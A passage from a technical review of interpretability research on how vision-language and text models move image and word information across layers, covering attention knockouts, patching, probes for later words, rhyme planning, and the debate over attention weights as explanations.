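| Blocked route | Layers with an effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| image to question | 0–4 | about −60%, averaged over all six types |
| image to question | around 10 | about −21%, averaged over four types; less for the other two |
| question to last position | middle layers | up to about −30% when choosing an attribute |
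| image to last position | almost none | negligible, except slightly for an object's place in the picture |
| last position to itself | none | negligible |

To find out what moved in each of the first two steps, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches that showed objects named in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question's words first take in general information about the whole picture in the lower layers, then information about the relevant objects in lower-to-middle layers. The combined result then moves to the last position. (The abstract places this last step in the higher layers, while the results place it in the middle ones.)

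The logit lens showed a matching pattern for the answer itself. Around the middle of LLaVA-1.5-13b, the probability of the correct answer at the last position rose from near 0 to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. The answer first appeared with a lower-case initial ("wood"), and the capitalised form ("Wood") replaced it after about layer 20, so a researcher who tracked only the capitalised form would have placed the prediction too late.

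The other three models gave broadly similar results, but the first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7b. Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b showed only one drop until Zhang and colleagues blocked the two groups of patches separately, and it had no lower-case stage.

### What happens in the early layers

The large drop in the first layers could mean that the question's words need the image there, but Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *VisiPruner*. They propose that early visual tokens serve mainly as attention sinks, which absorb attention weight without supplying much information. Blocking all of them pushes that weight onto other tokens and disturbs the calculation, as in the train example.

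The test moves all the attention weight on the image to a single randomly chosen patch, keeping the total the same. One patch doesn't contain all the information in the image, so if the early layers were collecting that information, this merging should lower accuracy nearly as much as blocking does. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, which is 61.95% with no intervention.

| Layers | Text can't attend to the image | All attention to the image goes to one patch |
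|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| 9–15 | 51.73% | 49.42% |

Merging restored almost all the lost accuracy in the early layers and none of it in layers 9–15, so most of the early loss came from the disturbance, while the middle layers needed the image's content. Fan and colleagues found that the first layer was the most sensitive. In layers 2–7, tokens in the system prompt could absorb the attention weight instead.

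This explanation also fits which patches produced each of Zhang and colleagues' two drops. The patches outside the relevant objects usually make up most of the picture, so blocking them removes most of the available sinks, while blocking a few object patches leaves plenty. One of their checks counts somewhat against the explanation, because the first drop remained even though they apparently left the patches with unusually large vectors, about three per picture, unblocked. But those patches kept only their own share of the weight, whereas Fan and colleagues gave a single patch the whole share. Applying the merging test to LLaVA-1.5-13b and measuring the answer's probability would settle the question more directly.

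The two sets of results differ less than they appear to, because one measures probability and the other accuracy. An answer whose probability falls by 60%, from 0.90 to 0.36, may still be the most probable one, so accuracy may not change.

Fan and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the shallow layers as independent of vision. In another of their comparisons, intervening in layers 1–7 lowered the score on MME, a broad test of perception, from 1507.6 to 1411.2, while intervening in layers 9–15 lowered it to 722.6. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) supports the milder claim that early layers do little to refine the visual tokens. When the tokens skipped the first six layers, general performance held steady or improved slightly.

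Studies agree more about the middle layers. The second drop in Zhang and colleagues' results came from windows around layer 10 of 40. Fan and colleagues' critical range is layers 9–15 of 32, close to where Yu and Lee located the decision in LLaVA-1.5 using probes. *Mechanisms of Object Localization* also finds that LLaVA models need access to the object in early to middle layers and hardly at all later. Within layers 9–15, blocking the 10% of visual tokens that received the most attention cut GQA accuracy to 54.09%, while blocking the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93%. In the first two layers, blocking the most attended 10% made no difference.

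### Whether late layers still need the image

Fan and colleagues conclude that deep layers discard visual tokens. When they removed these tokens from layer 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B onwards, GQA accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.91%. Removing them from layer 20 onwards lowered it to 59.13%, so on this test the answers stopped depending on these tokens somewhere between layers 20 and 26. Zhang and colleagues removed the visual tokens from the last 20 of LLaVA-v1.6-13B's 40 layers without losing accuracy on the questions they tested.

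Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, report that some models use the image again at a late layer. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, setting the hidden states of all visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Accuracy collapsed when they did this at a few layers, all within roughly the first 20, and was largely stable when they did it at later layers. But in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, accuracy dropped again at a deep layer, such as layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5. Song and colleagues call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL showed no such drop.

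The comparison with a glance goes beyond the evidence. A hidden state is a running sum, so setting it to zero erases what every earlier layer added. Unless the researchers restore the original states, later layers also have to work without them, and zeroing at layer 25 would remove everything that zeroing at layer 29 removes. A model that needed the image at layer 29 should then fail in both cases, so a drop at 29 alone would suggest that the zeros themselves caused it. If Song and colleagues did restore the states after each layer, their result is hard to reconcile with another finding, that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 0.04 points on GQA when it had no visual tokens from layer 26 onwards. Song and colleagues also found that attention in the LLaVA models changes at layer 29, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

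In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) provide better evidence of late use by replacing visual tokens instead of deleting them. They made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects. While the model answered a question about one picture, they replaced its visual tokens at a single layer with those of the other picture. The substituted states come from a real picture, so they are more natural than zeros, although they contradict the states in neighbouring layers.

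In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, swapping affected counting most near layer 12, where it changed 87.4% of answers. The effect on grounding (drawing a box around an object) peaked at layer 18, where the box moved to the object's place in the other picture in 100% of cases. The effect on reading text peaked at layer 22, where 92.8% of answers changed. Recognising whether an object was present depended mainly on layers 0–10, though swapping at almost all the other layers also had some effect.

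Shi and colleagues say that each function typically narrows down to two or three layers, but the ranges have clear peaks and no clear boundaries. Their introduction gives layers 14–16 for counting, yet they later select every layer where swapping changed the count at all, which gives 12 layers. The scores also measure different things. A moved box shows that the model used the new picture, while a changed count could be a mistake.

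Shi and colleagues also removed all visual tokens from a given layer onwards and measured accuracy on ordinary tests.

| Model and layers without the image | Science questions (ScienceQA) | Is an object present? (POPE) | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Reading text (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 68.8 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| last 8 of 32 | 68.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| last 16 | 68.7 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 |
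| last 20 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| last 24 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 87.2 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| last 4 of 28 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| last 8 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 |
| last 12 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 |

These results resolve much of the conflict over late layers. With the image removed from its last eight layers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could still say whether an object was present but could hardly read text. Removing visual tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B lowered its text-reading score from 48.7 to 12.0, although Zhang and colleagues had found the same removal harmless for their questions in a closely related model. The claim that deep layers discard the image is therefore roughly right for many questions about objects but wrong for reading text. The effect also depends on the model. Removing the image from about the last quarter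 of the layers lowered the reading score by 2.4 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 67.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Accuracy on ScienceQA barely changed when the image was available to only the first 12 of 32 layers. The model may have already extracted the information it needed from the image, or many of the questions may be answerable without it. In the second case, the benchmark could miss a dependence on the image in later layers.

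### Backup routes

When one route is blocked, information may also reach the answer through another. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes from the image to the answer. In the direct route, the last position attends to the visual tokens. In the text-mediated route, the question tokens attend to the visual tokens, and the last position then attends to the question tokens.

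They used causal patching, which replaces hidden states with those from a second run where the question is the same but the picture calls for a different answer. Suppose the first picture shows a cake and the second an apple. The restoration score measures how far the patch moves the model towards "apple":

$$\frac{P(\text{apple after the patch}) - P(\text{apple, first picture})}{P(\text{apple, second picture}) - P(\text{apple, first picture})}$$

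If "apple" has a probability of 0.05 with the first picture, 0.85 with the second and 0.65 after the patch, the score is 0.75. Patching the question's words at every layer makes the two routes conflict, because the words then carry information from one picture and the visual tokens carry information from the other. The table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the picture whose information the words carried.

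| Task | Simple coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| place of one object in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model named objects through the direct route and judged relations through the text-mediated one. The route it used to locate an object depended on the kind of picture. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the text-mediated route to name objects, with similar accuracy.

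These differences help explain why Neo and colleagues found a direct route for recognising objects while Zhang and colleagues found almost none. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two options, which favours the text-mediated route, and the other three mostly ask for more than an object's name.

Salazar and colleagues then blocked the direct route in tasks that normally use it. The models switched to the text-mediated route and kept up their performance. The researchers conclude that knockouts can reveal what a model could do, but not what it normally does. A model may normally use a route even if blocking it does no harm. Patching is a better test of normal use, though it mixes states that would never occur together.

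### Blocking the image at one word

All these results show in which layers the image matters, mostly for answers of a word or short phrase. In a longer answer, the model may need the image for some words and not for others. Gupta and colleagues studied this with 938 photographs of fruit, each paired with an unrelated maths puzzle. The model had to write a sentence naming the fruit, then a sentence answering the puzzle.

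Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. When Gupta and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. The image's share of total attention, averaged over all layers and heads, was 0.03 to 0.06 higher at the fruit's name than at the words leading up to it. Attention to the image could also stay high one step later, once the fruit's name was part of the input, so a peak doesn't always mark a word that needs the picture.

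They tested whether the prediction needs the image by blocking attention to it in two ways, both applied in all layers. Lazy blocking stops only the current position from attending to the image, so information about the image can still reach that position through others, as it could from the cake to "the" through "eat" in the earlier example. Total blocking prevents this by stopping every position after the image from attending to it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same kind of leak when a knockout hides the question from the answer position, because punctuation and the closing words of the prompt can still carry the question's content forward.

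The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model identified correctly.

| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| total, only at the words before it | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

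The image was necessary for generating the fruit's name but not the words "the fruit in the image is". With total blocking, LLaVA-OneVision 7B did no better than always answering "apple", which would score 17%. Both 7B models lost about 18 points more with total blocking than with lazy blocking, which shows how much visual information can pass through intermediate positions. In Qwen2.5-VL, the question came before the image, so the causal mask prevented the question's words from holding any visual information. The information that leaked under lazy blocking must have passed through the formatting markers after the image or the words the model had already written.

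The smallest model reversed the pattern, with an accuracy of 6.4% under lazy blocking and 31.1% under total blocking. Lazy blocking leaves more information available, so accuracy doesn't simply measure how much information the block removed. Gupta and colleagues found that lazy blocking led this model to give strange answers more often. It often named the fruit with a noun from the puzzle, such as "cookies" or "chairs". Qwen2.5-VL 7B instead often wrote that there was no image. Some Qwen answers began with a denial and then named the right fruit once the block had ended, and the scoring counted these as correct.

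Gupta and colleagues also strengthened attention instead of blocking it. In another task, a caption contradicted a photograph about where something was, and the model had to report both versions. LLaVA-OneVision 7B got both right in 21.3% of cases. Strengthening attention to the photograph and to the caption, each at the word in the answer that depended on it, raised this to 49.8%. Strengthening attention to the photograph throughout the answer lowered it to 8.6%.

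Because both methods act on all layers at once, they show when the model needs the image but not in which layer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a design that can test both. It blocks the question and the answer separately, and can start the block at a chosen layer or after a chosen number of generated words. In longer answers, a block that changes one word also changes the text that every later word depends on. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), which covers several questions about one picture, handles this by keeping the earlier answers fixed, so the runs it compares differ only in their attention masks.

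### Which answers and models the tests cover

Zhang and colleagues analysed only questions that the model had answered correctly, and chose question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13b was more than 80% accurate. Salazar and colleagues required correct answers for both pictures in a pair. Selecting correct answers makes the results easier to interpret, but the results may not apply to errors, where the image's information may have stopped at some layer or taken another route. The selection also makes drops look larger, because an answer with a starting probability of 0.95 has little room to rise, and even a random disturbance will mostly lower it. This is less of a problem for locating the effect, because the same questions showed little change when Zhang and colleagues blocked other layers.

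All the models have internal states that researchers can change. Zhang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues included the InternVL, Qwen and MobileVLM families as well as LLaVA. Gupta and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Salazar and colleagues repeated their main findings in LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Read Together, Answer Apart* adds Gemma-4-12B and Ministral-3-8B. Shi and colleagues mention models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their main results only go up to 13 billion.

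Newer designs may need different tools. A standard knockout can't block the flow of information through Qwen3.5's linear-attention layers, because they have no softmax scores to set to minus infinity.

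## Looking for words further ahead than the next one

Altmann and Kamide's listeners often looked at the cake after hearing "eat" and before the noun began. A model that predicted similarly would hold information about "cake" at the position of "eat", even though the next word is "the". Surprisal and the logit lens concern only the next word, so researchers have built tests for information about later words. Nearly all of these tests are for text-only models.

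### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked what a single hidden state reveals about later words in GPT-J-6B, a text model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then, once "New" is part of its input, "York". They wanted to know whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York".

One of their methods resembles the tuned lens but aims one position further on:

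$$\hat{h}^{L}_{t+1} = W_l\,h^{l}_{t} + b_l$$

Here $h^{l}_{t}$ is the state at "in" after layer $l$, and $\hat{h}^{L}_{t+1}$ estimates the state at "New" after the last layer, $L$. The model's usual output step turns the estimate into a word. About 25% of the time, the map from layer 14 gave the word that GPT-J went on to produce.

A stronger method moves the hidden state into a different input, made of ten trained vectors, and lets the remaining layers process it. Its accuracy for the word after next peaked at 48%, also at layer 14, compared with 20.1% for a simple table of which word tends to follow which. Information about that word therefore seems easiest to recover halfway through the model, whereas accuracy for the next word peaked in the last layer.

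The 48% overstates what the hidden state holds, because this method also gives the model the word in between, such as "New" before it has to produce "York". The linear map isn't given that word, and its 25% is not far above the word-pair table's result. Running the trained vectors with "New" and an unrelated hidden state would show how much of the 48% comes from "New" alone.

### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

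In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on large models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to predict the token $k$ positions later, using 1,200 passages of general text. A probe succeeded if the right token was among its top five guesses. The baseline always guessed the most frequent tokens. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer of the three models.

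This is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, because a probe this large, trained on so little data, could easily miss a faint signal. The probe maps Qwen3-32B's hidden state of 5,120 numbers to its 151,936 vocabulary entries, which takes 778 million weights, and the training passages provided only about 100,000 positions.

It may also be better to look for the coming topic rather than the exact word. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states at a paragraph break in a small Llama model, put them into an otherwise blank input and let the model continue writing. The generated text had a similarity of 0.43 to the real next paragraph, compared with 0.20 for a blank start and 0.50 for a start with that paragraph's first five tokens. In a 42-layer model, layers 25–35 had the most influence on the coming topic. But the prompt in that test had named the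 topic, so those layers may have carried it forward from the prompt rather than predicted it.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed hidden states into a small set of codes instead of using probes, then measured how much information the codes for earlier and later states share. They found that how far ahead this shared information extends depends on the task. Where local syntax determines the text, it was concentrated near the next token.

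### A stricter definition of planning

Even a successful probe would not show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, but the task requires no planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a definition that requires an intervention. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's feed-forward output as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction is called a feature. A feature at an earlier position counts as a plan for a later token if it meets two conditions:

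1. The model's output step, applied to the feature's direction, ranks the later token near the top.
2. Subtracting a multiple of that direction from the hidden state, and letting the model write on, changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

Suppose a "cake" feature is active at "will" in "the boy will eat the cake". The feature passes the test if subtracting it changes the words leading to the noun, as in "the boy will push his train". It fails if the result is "the boy will eat the sandwich", because only the noun has changed.

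The best-known case that fits the definition comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to Nainani and colleagues, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude had written any of the second line, which normally ended "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

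Given the same couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation. In some programming tasks, the same model did have features that met both conditions. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. As the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature already encoded the "1" that came eight tokens later. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

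### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a natural test at a shorter distance, because it depends on the sound of the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies this choice in three text models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

They first found a direction $d$ in each model's word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it on words such as "apple" and "banana", and it correctly classified 129 of 132 cases with misleading spelling, such as "hour" and "university". Next, they trained a Future Lens map from the position before the article to the final state at the article, from which the model predicts the following word. In late layers, the map's top five guesses included that word in about 90% of cases at best, well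 above the rate for randomly chosen positions.

To test whether the model uses this forecast, Kim and Lee carried $d$ back through the map:

$$s_l = \frac{W_l^{\top} d}{\lVert W_l^{\top} d \rVert}$$

They then changed the hidden state's component along $s_l$ to the value typical of the other article. This flipped 84–90% of the model's choices at the best layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the forecast reached 81.8%, compared with 45.1% at random positions. The intervention flipped 86.1% of that model's articles at layer 78 of 80.

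The 90% applies to predictable text, because Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model's top guess was right for both the article and the next word. They filtered the random positions the same way, so the comparison is fair. The flips are harder to interpret. A state that is about to produce "an" almost always precedes a vowel sound, so the map could have learned just that association. Pushing back along $s_l$ would then change the article directly, even if the model had not predicted a particular next word. The flips were confined to the last layers, which fits this explanation and Kim and Lee's equally well.

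Hanna and Ameisen intervened on features for the word itself. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B has active features for "accountant", and it writes "an". Across such prompts, setting features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had wrongly preferred "a". Both effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, which suggests that "accountant" acts largely through features that favour "an". This is better evidence that the later word influences the earlier one. (Nainani and colleagues' definition doesn't quite cover the case, since no token stands between "an" and "accountant".)

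Only the 14B model chose "an" reliably, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Kim and Lee probably succeeded with models of similar size partly because their filter removed the failures.

### Where the rhyme is held

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's intervention on Claude's rhyme in the carrot couplet worked only at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, inserting features for another word made 70% of lines end in that word. Anthropic's researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems.

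Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in open models. They took two versions of a couplet whose first lines ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched one position between them. The table gives the percentage of completed lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched that position in all layers.

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
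|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break to choose its rhyme. Patching one layer at a time showed that the effect moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62 and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Probes could also read the rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, so those models held the information there but did not rely on it.

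Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put between 95% and 99% of their attention on the rhyme word, but patching those three together changed almost no rhymes. Patching all five changed 46%. Even an attention weight of 0.99 was therefore a poor guide to how much a head mattered without the others.

These heads move information about a word that the model has already read. Ma and Rui counted rhymes but not changes in the words before them, and the prompts they list already include the opening of the second line. Their result locates the rhyme constraint, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition of planning. The 63% is also uncertain (95% interval: 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

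Hanna and Ameisen did examine the words leading up to the rhyme. When they steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the larger models produced it in up to about 40% of couplets. However, the line written under steering made the new rhyme no easier to produce than the original line did.

Smaller models mostly seem to determine the rhyme late in the line. Jacopin replaced the state at the line break, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the state from a poem that was identical except for the word to be rhymed. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. In another test, adding a feature for a chosen word at the line break made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but did not change the rhyme. An intervention can therefore strongly affect the next word without affecting words further ahead.

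Model size doesn't fully explain whether the rhyme can be steered from the line break. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, could steer it in Gemma 2 9B, where a feature at layer 20 for words like "night" is active at both the line break and the rhyme word, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and Rui found no effect in Gemma-3-12B, which is larger than Gemma 2 9B, although the two teams used different methods.

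### Images and video

No test of this kind seems to have been published for a model that processes images or video. The closest is *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of videos and found that words for objects and actions became readable in the middle-to-late layers. Amplifying selected attention heads in layers 20–25 raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on questions about time and order from 73.6% to 76.0%, though the same layers gave smaller gains or losses in other models.

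As with still images, these readings show recognition rather than prediction. In one clip of a person standing up, words for sitting persisted even after the person had begun to rise. Video would suit a look-ahead test well because the causal mask prevents an early frame's tokens from drawing on later frames. If "standing" became readable before the person moved, it would have to be a prediction.

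*Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025) describes a model that plans actions from visual input, but it was trained to predict several tokens at once, so it doesn't show what an ordinary next-word model represents about later words. Gupta and colleagues' fruit experiment is more relevant. Blocking the image only at the words before the fruit's name didn't hurt performance, so the models didn't need to prepare the name in advance, though they may still do so when nothing is blocked.

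A direct test could combine the article with the picture:

1. Make pairs of pictures that both show a boy, an apple and a cake. He holds the apple in one and the cake in the other. The text is always "the boy will eat", so the model has to continue with "an apple" or "a cake".
2. At each layer, train a probe on the state at "eat" to predict the noun that the model later writes, and test it on new pictures. The text gives no clue, and recognising the objects isn't enough because both are always present. Other pairs should use more foods for each article, or the probe could succeed by detecting "an".
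3. At a layer where the probe succeeds, replace the state at "eat" with the one from the other picture. If the model uses a forecast of the noun, "an apple" should become "a cake". Swapping an apple for an orange should change the noun but not the article.
4. Repeat the swap with the image blocked at every position after "eat", since the model could otherwise get the original noun from the picture again.

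The third step should cover every layer, including those where the probe fails. If the article changes only when the swap happens in the last layer or two, the swap may have replaced a choice of "an" that was already made, so the change doesn't show that the noun played any part.

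## The argument over attention weights as explanations

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether large attention weights, like those of the rhyme heads in Gemma-3-27B, explain anything. The argument began with much smaller models, which sorted texts into a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews.

In most of these classifiers, a recurrent network (usually a type called an LSTM) read the text word by word in both directions and produced a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention step then combined the states into a prediction:

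$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Each text has one row of weights, so researchers don't have to choose a head or layer. They often coloured the words by weight and took the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

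An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the output depended on, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, but the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation can't be used to test its faithfulness.

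Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a model to predict how one person or thing in a sentence regards another. They also trained its attention to match the words that annotators had marked as reasons. On the MPQA dataset, crowd workers found the trained weights sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for weights without this training. The researchers then masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. On average, this word ranked only 17th by trained attention, and the words above it held 0.69 of the total weight, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking.

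On another dataset, where annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average, the same training moved the most influential word from about eighth place to second. Attention can therefore be both plausible and faithful, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. For example, a match between attention and human gaze is evidence only of plausibility.

### Agreement with other measures

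Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give a different output.

To test agreement, they used two other measures. One was the gradient, which is how much the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in output after removing the word altogether. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

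$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of words in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.40 means that the two measures put 70% of pairs in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. The table gives averages, split by class where the task has classes. The "averaging" model has no recurrent network and processes each word separately before the attention step.

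| Dataset and task | Gradient, recurrent | Removal, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of sentences | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
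| Diabetes, no or yes, from hospital notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute or chronic, from hospital notes | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention weights agreed more closely with gradients in the averaging model, partly because the gradient for a word in such a model, with the weights held fixed, is its attention weight multiplied by a number that depends on the word. Agreement with word removal, which doesn't hold the weights fixed, was also higher in the averaging model, by about 0.375. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement. Each of its hidden states can hold information about the whole text, so a weight on the position of "waste" isn't necessarily a weight on the word "waste".

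Kendall's $\tau$ may also make attention look worse than it is. A hospital note in the diabetes task has 1,858 words on average, or 1.7 million pairs of words, and most of those pairs probably contain two irrelevant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but point out that gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, even though the same noise affects that comparison. They could not rule out that attention ranks the right few words at the top and orders the rest at random.

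### Different weights, same output

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). To measure the difference they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

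$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde{\alpha}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\tilde{\alpha} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \tilde{\alpha})$$

where KL is the average log ratio between two distributions. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all.

For one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Adversarial weights that favoured "was" gave the same probability, and shuffling the original weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. All the datasets included many texts for which very different weights gave nearly the same output, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

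The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling the weights greatly changed the outputs for these notes, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are almost certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction fails without attention on them. But in the rank test, these notes scored lower than the non-diabetic ones (0.38 against 0.47), so the results conflict on where attention succeeds as an explanation.

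Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why changing the weights so often makes little difference. The score inside $\sigma$ can be rewritten as

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

so it is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would give on their own. If all of those scores lie between −4.7 and −4.5, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Tutek and Šnajder found this kind of uniformity in recurrent classifiers, where even the hidden state of a neutral word could give nearly the final prediction by itself.

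Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty in training that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. For IMDb reviews, this hardly affected the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, which went from 0.883 to 0.871. But shuffling the weights now lowered the score by 0.433, compared with 0.134 without the penalty. The weights therefore matter much more in such a model, though they also had some effect in the ordinary one. This still doesn't show faithfulness, which Tutek and Šnajder define partly by whether the weights fall on words that a human reader would consider relevant. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, that criterion tests plausibility.

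### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention correctly ranks the hidden states entering the attention step, however those states relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions from a website into five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith removed a hidden state by setting its attention weight to 0 and rescaling the others, which amounts to attention knockout.

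Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but seldom by enough to change the decision. In recurrent classifiers whose last attention step covered whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84.2–89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy explains part of this result. If several sentences of a question are clearly about sport, the model can lose any one of them and still choose the right topic.

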